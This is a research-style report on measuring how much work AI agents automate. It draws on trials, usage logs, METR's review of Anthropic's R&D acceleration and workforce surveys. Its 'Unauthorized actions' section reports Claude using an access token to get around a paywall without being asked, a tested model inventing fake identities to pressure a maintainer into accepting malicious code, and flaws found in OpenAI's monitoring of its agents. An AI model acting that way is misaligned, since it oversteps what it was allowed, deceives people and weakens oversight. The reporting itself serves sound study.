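Alibaba later tested an agent that dealt with customers itself. The trial covered 647 customer service workers over 17 days in August 2024 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). A randomly chosen 302 of them had the agent take on standardized requests while they watched and stepped in when necessary, and they handled all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

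Only 5.8% of chats were standardized enough for the agent. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week, but the ratings they gave fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly.

The researchers also sorted the agent's chats by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

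| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software passed a technical problem to the worker | 44.1% | +19.1% | Not significant |
| Software passed an unhappy customer to the worker | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

The agent finished 35% of its chats, which made up 5.8% of the total, so it finished about 2% of all chats. A person had to take over almost two-thirds of the agent's chats, and those took longer than if the person had started them. This is a real workplace example of the time lost to failure in the delegation formula, although the technology is more than two years old.

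The figures in the table are weaker evidence than the overall results because the researchers did not randomize how chats ended. They matched chats on 12 characteristics, including the type of request and the customer's history, but could not match them on how hard they turned out to be. The chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier than average, which would exaggerate the time it saved. Some of the unhappy customers would probably have become unhappy even if a person had handled their chat.

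A shorter chat also does not mean an equal saving in labor. The workers typically handled about three chats at once, so shortening one chat by a minute freed only part of a minute of their attention. They gave some of that attention to customers the agent could not serve. Chats with those customers became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09, a benefit that a study of only the agent's own chats would not have measured.

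### Job interviews by an AI

A recruitment trial came closer to replacement, because AI took over the whole interview stage for some applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Over three months in 2025, the company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a recruiter or the AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring.

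Of the applicants whom the AI interviewed, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those whom recruiters interviewed. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 17% more likely to be hired and still employed a month later. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of the recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. These recruiters underestimated AI, whereas METR's developers overestimated it, so no simple correction will make workers' opinions a reliable measure of AI's performance.

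The higher offer rate could partly reflect how recruiters judged the interviews. They knew which ones the AI had conducted and scored them slightly higher, at an average of 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90 for the interviews they had held themselves. The difference in retention is harder to explain this way. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. The latest version of the study, by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

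It is less clear whether the company saved any working time. Among the remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. A recruiter who didn't hold the interview has to review it before deciding. But much of the extra wait may have been time in a queue, and Jabarian and Henkel measured the wait in days, not in recruiters' hours. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes. If human interviews were about as long, and a recruiter needed ten extra minutes to review an AI interview, the time saved would be roughly zero.

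The work was also unusually easy to hand over, because recruiters already followed a fixed question guide and the company needed tens of thousands of similar interviews. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian himself cautioned that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

### From a speedup to automated hours

A 30% cut in the time a task takes means that AI has automated 30% of the work only if the measured tasks were typical of the job, the result was equally good and nobody else had to do more.

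People tend to give AI the tasks where it helps. If AI halves the time an analyst spends on tasks that take up a fifth of the job, it saves 10% of the analyst's working time. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers in 66 organizations, in which active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less a week on email. That is only 5% of a 40-hour week, though it may be a large share of the time they spend on email. The researchers detected no wider change in how the workers divided their time among tasks.

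A formula in a note by METR (2026) converts a speedup in coding into a gain for an AI researcher's whole job:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, g is the speedup in coding, U is the resulting increase in output, and σ is how well extra code can substitute for everything else the work needs, such as ideas and discussions with colleagues. If coding took half the time and becomes twice as fast, U is 1.33 when extra code cannot substitute for anything else (σ close to 0) and 1.5 when it is a fairly good substitute (σ equal to 2). If coding becomes ten times as fast, U is 1.8 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. METR doesn't know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tests a range. Because of this uncertainty, coding speed alone becomes a worse guide to the researcher's total output as AI gets better at coding.

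The formula also assumes that the researcher spends all the saved time producing more. A company might instead cut hours, by a quarter for the same output if U is 1.33, and a trial that times individual tasks cannot show which it would do. The researcher may also spend some of the saved time on the same task. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when AI was allowed. They may have been adding useful features, or the AI may just have written more code than the task needed.

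Generative AI can raise or lower the quality of people's work, even when it makes them faster. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, randomly assigned 128 employees of an industrial company to do three tasks with or without it. AI made people faster at all three. It improved their results when they had to organize knowledge or create something new, but worsened them when they had to acquire knowledge, which measuring time alone would have missed.

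The people who check the work are often outside the trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), an observational study of 718 companies, found that adopting coding agents raised the number of code changes that programmers submitted for review by 23%. The number of issues the companies resolved did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Even METR's first trial, which counted the time programmers spent on corrections after a review, left out the reviewers' time.

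### How to test delegation directly

To measure how many hours agents replace, a company could randomly assign whole pieces of work to an agent or a person. Suppose the finance department produces forty monthly budget reports. It lists every report due, then randomly assigns half to an agent and half to its analysts. Nobody may withdraw a report because it looks easy or hard for AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. The analysts may use AI as they normally do, so the trial compares an agent with the way people actually work.

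The agent would receive the same request as an analyst, with the same access to files, email and colleagues. If it failed and a person took over, the report and the hours that person spent on it would still count as the agent's. Dropping such cases would be a serious mistake, because comparing only the reports that the agent completes would favor it. *Better Together* (2025) describes a recruitment experiment in which only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. Those applicants may well have been keener than the rest, so judging the AI interview by them alone could favor it in the same way.

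Everyone involved would record the time they spent on each report, including the colleague in facilities who answered the agent's questions and the manager who sent the draft back. The recording would have to continue for a few months afterward to catch errors that surface late. If H_agent and H_person are the average hours of human work per report in the two groups, then

automated share of hours = 1 − H_agent / H_person.

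For example, analysts might need six hours to write a report themselves. Each report from the agent might need half an hour of instruction and an hour of checking, and a quarter of the reports might need a complete redo, which adds an average of an hour and a half. Analysts would then spend three hours per report, so the automated share for this work would be 50%.

The figure means little if the agent's reports are worse, so experienced people from other departments would grade all the reports without knowing who wrote them. The company would remove names and put every report into the same template. It could also ask the graders to guess who wrote each report. If they were right much more often than chance, the disguise would have failed. Graders would need the underlying accounts and enough time to check them, because a polished report can still use the wrong month's figure.

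Such a trial would have to be large. If 90% of the analysts' reports are acceptable, a company might want to show that the agent's rate is no more than five percentage points lower. It would need about 445 reports in each group, or 890 in all, to have an 80% chance of showing this for an equally good agent, with a one-sided 5% risk of error. At forty reports a month, the trial would take 22 months, and the agent would be badly out of date by the end. Twenty similar companies working together could finish in a little over a month.

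The two groups could also affect each other. If the analysts have to fix the agent's failures, their own reports may take longer, which would make the agent look better by comparison. If the agent relieves them of dull work, their own reports may improve, as the other chats did at Alibaba. Randomly assigning agents to whole departments would capture both effects but require many more departments.

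Even a successful trial of this kind would be evidence only that agents can finish delegated tasks. To test whether they can hold a continuing role, a group of companies with many similar vacancies could randomly assign agents to some and people to others, then follow both for a year. They would record the work completed, the hours colleagues spent helping, and how often managers asked for a person instead of an agent.

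## Records of AI agents in use

Until companies run trials like these, most of the evidence about delegation in ordinary work comes from AI companies' logs of how people use their products. The logs cover far more work than any trial, and they record tasks people really wanted done. But they cover only what happens between a person's request and the agent's last reply. Estimating how many hours the agent replaced also requires knowing what the person would have done without it and what happened to the result.

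### What agents are allowed to do

The agents on sale at the end of 2026 differ mainly in whom they serve and what they can access. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, each work for one person. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions, and on December 2 opened them to people paying $20 a month. Meta sells a rival called Muse.

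Claude Tag works for a whole team in its Slack channels. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read and edit a software project's files and run the programs they write. Anthropic's Cowork does similar work on other office tasks. A user can schedule a recurring job and approve the agent's steps from a phone (Collab365 Spaces, 2026).

OpenAI and Meta have announced large numbers of users, but neither company's figure measures how much work people delegate to agents. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. A weekly user may have asked only one question, and someone with a Muse account may never have given the agent a task.

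Much AI use is also unrelated to work. Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of Claude chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use. Even people who use AI for work may not delegate much. In a survey of 1,260 researchers reported in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run the analysis themselves.

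Time spent using an agent is also an ambiguous measure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That shows how important the tool has become to them, but the number could fall if agents needed less attention, as could the share of work hours that AI assists.

### How conversations become "automation" or "augmentation"

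In the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) explains that it asks Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts instead of having its staff read the conversations one by one. The questions include how much freedom the user gave the AI and whether the purpose was work, study or personal.

One of the labels describes how the user works with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user asks for a finished task and contributes little or nothing along the way. This includes directive requests, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Other patterns, such as asking for an explanation or developing a draft together, count as augmentation. The boundary is sometimes awkward, because a user who sends an email back for changes three times is supervising the work quite closely, but the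 conversation still counts as automation.

In November 2025, 52% of Claude conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Automation is much more common when businesses connect their own software to Claude through its application programming interface (API). eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, which covers a September 2025 report, puts it at nearly eight in ten of those interactions. This is partly because of how the software works. For example, a program may send Claude ten thousand invoices to sort without any back-and-forth. An employee may still check the results in another system.

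The November split moved back toward augmentation after earlier samples with more automation. Work moving between products could produce such a change even if people had not become more cautious about delegating. The Decoder reported that by February 2026, coding was shifting from Anthropic's chat website to the API, where Claude Code accounts for a growing share of use.

Suppose that 40 of 100 chat conversations are about coding and 28 of those are automated, as are 18 of the other 60. The automated share is 46%. Half of the coding then moves to a coding agent, which automates 18 of those 20 tasks. The chat website now has 80 conversations, 32 of them automated, so its share drops to 40%. Across both products the share has risen to 50%, but someone who looked only at the chat figures would conclude that it had fallen.

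The June report handles this better by comparing the same kind of output in different products. It rates how many decisions the user leaves to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more within the same tasks. For example, a typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

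Better models do not explain the whole gap. Among conversations that used Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. The product may account for less than that, because people who like to delegate may be the ones who choose Claude Code. Still, the comparison suggests that delegation could grow considerably without better models, as people move to products designed for it.

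Anthropic also found that in chat and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations have 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude writes 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic takes this as a sign of augmentation, since people do not contribute less when Claude produces more. But the extra turns could also be corrections, and the comparison leaves out Claude Code, where people delegate most.

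### Who decides, and who interrupts

Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject, possibly because experts can specify what they want and notice mistakes early. This pattern means that some of the agent's apparent independence comes from the skill of the person directing it, and an employer who removed that person would probably get worse work.

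Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three outside research groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, studied roughly 250,000 conversations and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it may seem to contradict it, because a person can delegate important work and still decide what the work should be. "Consequential" describes the stakes of a task, not how carefully anyone checked the result.

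Anthropic has also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. In a study from early 2026, quoted by Ftrain, the company found that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter. At the time, METR estimated that the best Claude model could complete tasks of nearly five hours in about half of attempts.

METR's figure is in human working time, so if an agent works five times as fast as a person, its 42 minutes equal three and a half hours of human work. METR's agents also run unattended, whereas in practice Claude pauses to ask questions and users interrupt it. Even so, the median suggests that most people were giving the agent far smaller tasks than it could sometimes handle. The numbers predate several generations of models, so they are a better guide to users' habits than to current run times.

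The same study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving everything and started watching for trouble. This form of supervision takes less effort per action, but it works only if the person is paying attention when something goes wrong.

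### What the logs leave out

A company may use agents from three AI developers, and each developer sees only the work done with its own agents. If a finance department's requests to Claude drop by half, the department may have gone back to spreadsheets or switched to a competitor. Claude's users are also unusual. For its June report, Anthropic linked the logs of about 9,700 users to their survey answers. Around 30% of these users worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women.

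The logs also don't record whether anybody used the output. Anthropic's classifier found a finished product, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code, in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. That figure would include a budget report that an analyst deleted an hour later. This limitation deserves attention because Chen and Stratton found that coding agents led to more code changes but no significant rise in resolved issues.

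The hardest thing to establish is what the person would have done without the agent. In its survey of AI users, METR warns that people may take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that would not have been worth doing before. Suppose an analyst asks an agent for ten extra charts that would have taken eight hours to make by hand. Multiplying the number of charts by the time each would have taken gives a saving of eight hours, but the agent replaced none of the analyst's work because the analyst would not have made the charts by hand.

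Asking users directly fills only some of these gaps. Large majorities of Anthropic's respondents said AI had made their work faster, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. That result held after Anthropic accounted for how long they had been using Claude, but it is weak evidence that delegation is good for a worker's prospects, because enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more.

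### Ninety percent of the code, a quarter of the research

If AI agents come to work as colleagues, they should do so first at the companies that make them. Staff there know what the models can do and don't need to be persuaded to try them, and computers can test much of the output. Among these companies, Anthropic has published the most striking numbers.

In June 2026, The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of code contributions, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. Yet Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, the first of which includes that estimate. The others cover how well people oversee the agents and how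 the company divides its computing power.

| Figure | Period | What it measures | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | September 2026 | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Company records |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026, against 2021–2024 | Code merged per contributor per day | Company records |
| 26% | August 2026 | AI research and development that Claude led, under human supervision | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
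| About 2 times | October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace at which models improve on well-specified tasks | METR's judgment, from benchmarks and internal data |
| About 80% | October 2026 | Share of that acceleration due to AI | METR's guess |

The first and third figures differ because writing code and leading research are different activities. Suppose a researcher notices that a model has stopped improving during training, thinks of three possible causes, and asks Claude to write and run an experiment for each. The researcher then reads the results and decides what to try next. The researcher has led this work even though Claude wrote all of the code.

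The two numbers also come from different kinds of evidence. Records show who wrote a piece of code, but deciding who led a project takes judgment, and Anthropic had its own models make that judgment. An AI judge greatly overrated newer models' freelance projects, and AI may not do better at assigning credit for research. The rise from under 1% in February is probably more reliable than the exact level in August, as long as the raters applied the same standard in both months.

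In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive as before, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. For example, a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write them by hand and have Claude add 900 lines of tests and small tools, which would be 90% of the code. If each of Claude's lines is worth a tenth as much as one of the programmer's, the day's output has ten times as many lines as before but is worth only 1.9 times as much.

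In a note published by METR, a staff member came to a higher estimate from the increase in code. An eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, under every standard economic model in the note. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which Redwood disputes. Others at METR also disagreed with the note.

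Some evidence suggests that Claude is getting better at the part of the work that people still lead. The Next Web describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step at a selected moment is easier than running a project for a month, because someone has already recognized that there is a decision to make.

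### What METR concluded and could not disclose

Staff surveys were an important part of Anthropic's earlier case about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR (2026) reviewed that case in May 2026 and found that the survey provided little evidence, because it was small, asked coarse questions and relied on the kind of self-assessment that developers had previously gotten wrong. METR then sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to work at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

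The central public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump in the spring followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

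Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Nearly all of these tests have clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

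METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It was much less certain of its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the next year. But it concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers saw only "signs of life" that this might change soon.

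Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Midway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

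METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. These safeguards make it more likely that METR reported its honest opinion, but they don't let anyone else test that opinion. The public benchmark results are decent evidence of some acceleration, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends largely on data that outsiders have not seen.

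A discrepancy in Anthropic's statements shows why this access was useful. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "about two" would have been a better description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

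A company where agents write nearly all the code and lead a quarter of the research is strong evidence that people can delegate substantial tasks to agents. It is weaker evidence for the hours claim, because the company may well want more people to direct the extra research. Few other employers have as much work that a computer can check.

### Replacements that companies reversed

Customer service was one of the first areas where companies tried to replace people outright. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to a workplace tribunal. It said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted it had not properly considered the needs of the business,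 and let the employees keep their jobs.

The bank's figure should have raised doubts, because 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 people is about nine a day each, which is few for someone who answers phones full time. The number of calls a bot takes is also a poor measure of the work it saves if people have to take over the difficult ones, as they often did in Alibaba's trial.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a less clear-cut case. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it did not scale back the assistant,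 and by that November it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 agents. Newspaper stories about a company rehiring people can therefore mislead readers about whether its automated share of hours is rising or falling. Klarna calculated both equivalents itself, and neither is a count of job losses.

One user's experience with a much newer model suggests that people still need to spot some of the flaws in an agent's work. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 several whole projects before its public release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how it rebuilt a famously demanding 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website. Mollick found no major factual errors in the work, which he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was dull, the second resembled a children's game, and some of the commentary on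 poems ignored what Auden had said about them. Claude fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

Mollick also asked the model to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming local government projects, and read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. When it asked to start sending requests for public records, he told it to stop at a demonstration because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. His lack of trust ended the experiment before it could show whether the agent was capable of running the business.

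### Unauthorized actions

An agent with permission to act can do damage that an agent limited to writing drafts can't. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude obtained an access token and got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said Claude had not accessed any individual voter records. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test.

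Companies can monitor their agents, but the monitoring has faults too. METR and Redwood Research took part in a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes.

No published log gives a reliable rate of serious unauthorized actions by agents in ordinary offices, and most employers would find it hard to measure. If an agent does something seriously unauthorized in one task out of 10,000, a finance department that produces forty budget reports a month would expect one incident in about 21 years, so it would learn almost nothing from a first year without one. An organization that runs 5,000 tasks a day would expect one every two days. AI companies are therefore likely to discover these problems first, and smaller customers have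 to rely largely on incidents elsewhere when deciding how much to trust agents.

Companies usually respond by limiting what an agent can do without approval. A company can let an agent read the accounts and prepare a payment but require a person to release the money, or let it draft an email to the directors but not send it. These limits reduce the time an agent saves. If an agent preparing the October report has to ask for approval 20 times and each interruption takes the analyst three minutes, the approvals take up one of the four hours the agent would have saved.

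Removing the approvals recovers that hour but makes the company rely on somebody noticing a mistake in time. Many companies will probably sort steps by how easily they can be undone, and keep a person in charge of payments, contracts and messages to customers long after they stop checking arithmetic. How much an agent is used will then depend on its permissions as well as its skill. A usage record that shows people approving most steps could equally mean that the agent can't be trusted or that it hasn't yet had the chance to earn more trust.

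## Surveys, employment data and productivity statistics

Surveys can cover offices missing from an AI developer's logs, and payroll records and national accounts can show whether employers are paying for fewer hours of work. But most of these sources predate AI agents, and hardly any distinguish an agent from a chatbot.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The best regular survey of workers, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, reports that 40.5% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026.

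Other estimates range from 28% to nearly 90%. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) uses payment records from the financial company Ramp, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with a McKinsey survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For workers, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup study, and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults.

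| Source | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Any AI, in any business function, in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, via Benaich | Ramp's business customers | Paying for an AI product during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
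| McKinsey, via Benaich | Organizations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Gallup, via Chalfant | US employees | At least weekly | 28% |
| Harvard University | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI, for work | 40.5% |
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers | At least monthly, for work | 45% |

The biggest differences among the business figures come from who is in the sample. The Census Bureau counts every employer equally, regardless of size, and its survey finds much more AI use in large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a recent average of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment. More than a third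 of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's data cover only its own customers and miss free tools and AI features inside other software, although FRED Blog's summary describes them as showing that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI.

The wording of a survey question can change measured AI use as much as a year of growth does. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. When it asked about any business function instead, the figure rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence", in order to comply with an executive order. The share of businesses saying yes barely changed, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25%.

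Employers may also not know how much their staff use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations with high AI exposure. Even in workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them, about 40% of workers had used one for work, and roughly 7% did so daily. Employer surveys can also overstate use, because a company can truthfully say it uses AI when only a few of its employees do. In a survey of businesses around St. Louis, 34% said only a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly (St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*).

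None of these figures separates agents from other uses of AI. A company whose staff ask a chatbot to reword emails and a company whose agents process all its invoices would both answer yes, so all four claims about virtual coworkers could be false even if the figure were 100%.

### How much working time involves AI

Hours of AI use are more informative than the number of users. According to the Harvard tracker, workers used generative AI during 5.3% of all American work hours in August 2026. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects that share to reach 18% in 2030.

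The 5.3% is the middle of a wide range. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that respondents choose from brackets, such as one to four hours a day, and that the published number is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals their answers allow. Someone who reports one to four hours on each of three days could have used AI for 3 to 12 hours in total, and is counted as 7.5 hours.

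FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of assisted hours rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The share then fell in August. The share of workers using generative AI also fell, by nearly five percentage points from 45.2% in May (Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Each round of the survey had about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. Summer holidays may have contributed, or the August sample may have differed in a way that the weighting did not correct. The Census Bureau's figure for businesses kept rising through the same months, so one low reading is not good evidence that people are giving up on AI.

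The tracker also asks users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Their answers imply that AI saves 2.1% of all work hours across the economy. This is the closest existing statistic to the automated share of hours, because careful respondents will allow for the time they spent writing instructions and checking the output. The hours claim requires the automated share to exceed half in an occupation.

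The true figure could be lower, because people can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. It could also be higher, because the highest answer respondents can choose is "more than 4" hours a week, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, so someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves 20. The survey also leaves out any agent that has taken over a whole job, because no worker is left to report the saving.

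The missing detail about the workers who save the most time may be important. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all hours saved. Another 24% save between one and eight hours. Even if everyone in both groups saved only the minimum, the average across all workers would be 0.96 hours, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week, which is above the tracker's estimate. A shift toward delegation would probably appear first among the heaviest users, and an average across all workers would dilute it.

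### Which tasks people use it for

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), by the economists who produce the tracker, measures use task by task. The survey identified each respondent's occupation, listed its ten most important tasks, and asked which ones the person did and which they used AI for. The paper describes the result as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one in six occupations and for no individual task.

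Variation among people who do the same task helps show what limits AI use. If AI were unable to prepare a budget comparison, no analyst would use it for that. When some analysts do and others in similar jobs do not, the reason is more likely to be training, habit, company rules or access to data. Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task tend to extend it to others, which suggests that much of the effort is in learning to use it at all. If so, use should spread to more tasks as workers gain experience.

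Exposure scores predict between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative work, where many forecasts of displacement start, has high exposure but relatively low use, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills.

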